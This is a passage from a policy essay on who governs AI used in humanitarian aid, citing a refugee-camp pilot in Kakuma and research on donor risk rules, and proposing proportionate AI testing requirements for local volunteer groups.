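Neither argument settles who gets to decide. In December 2024, CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya ran a pilot in Kenya's Kakuma refugee camp and nearby Kalobeyei. CDAC Network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls the pilot the first documented effort to involve refugees in designing and governing AI, and reports that power imbalances undermined their involvement. The network's *Community-in-the-loop* argues that a human check isn't enough if it's done by a technical adviser at headquarters,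 and calls for affected people to share in design, deployment and oversight.

*From experimentation to engagement* (Suge, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) examines the paradox of participatory AI and power among displaced people. Pierluigi and colleagues cite it when they warn of "participation washing", or consultation with no real influence. The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Power, governance, and accountability in humanitarian artificial intelligence* warns that taking part can become a condition of getting help while others keep control of the data and decisions.

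The clearest test is whether the agency obeys when local people say no. In the invented district, a simple vote would let 60,000 valley speakers overrule 40,000 hill speakers, so each community should be able to refuse a function that handles its own members' messages. People need to give their views privately, because the Front could punish anyone who votes against its wishes or fill a public committee with its supporters. Kakuma is a refugee camp far from any front line in its own country, so the pilot doesn't show how well this would work where a commander is watching.

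Local groups must also be able to afford the safeguards. Carter and Satti interviewed 23 people, mostly online, between June 2023 and February 2024. An international aid worker told them that three-quarters of a funding proposal is now about managing risk, such as fraud and counterterrorism. Some donors said local groups couldn't meet accountability standards, though some of them acknowledged that donors had set those standards themselves. The sample is too small to show how common such problems are, but it shows how a rule meant to reduce one risk can create another. For example, a donor that funds only registered groups may push volunteers to register with an armed party.

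The paperwork also encourages groups to use AI. Lacombe Lavigne quotes a Sudanese volunteer who says they have relied on AI since the war began to meet donors' requirements, and cites research that found 40 to 59 percent of the content appeared in more than one report. If donors also required monthly paired tests and access records for every use of AI, large agencies could comply but many volunteer groups couldn't. The requirements should depend on what the AI does. A group whose AI assistant decides who sees a caseworker needs 200 test pairs, but a volunteer who uses AI to translate a funding proposal with no names in it doesn't.

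Donors should also promise not to cut a group's funding just because it reports suspected capture, or groups will have good reason to keep quiet. Donors have relaxed their rules before. Carter and Satti report that OCHA's fund for Sudan let agencies treat small grants to volunteer groups as donations, and allowed payments through informal money-transfer networks where banks weren't an option. A donor could be similarly flexible about testing by paying one team to run paired tests for several local groups, instead of requiring each group to hire its own.
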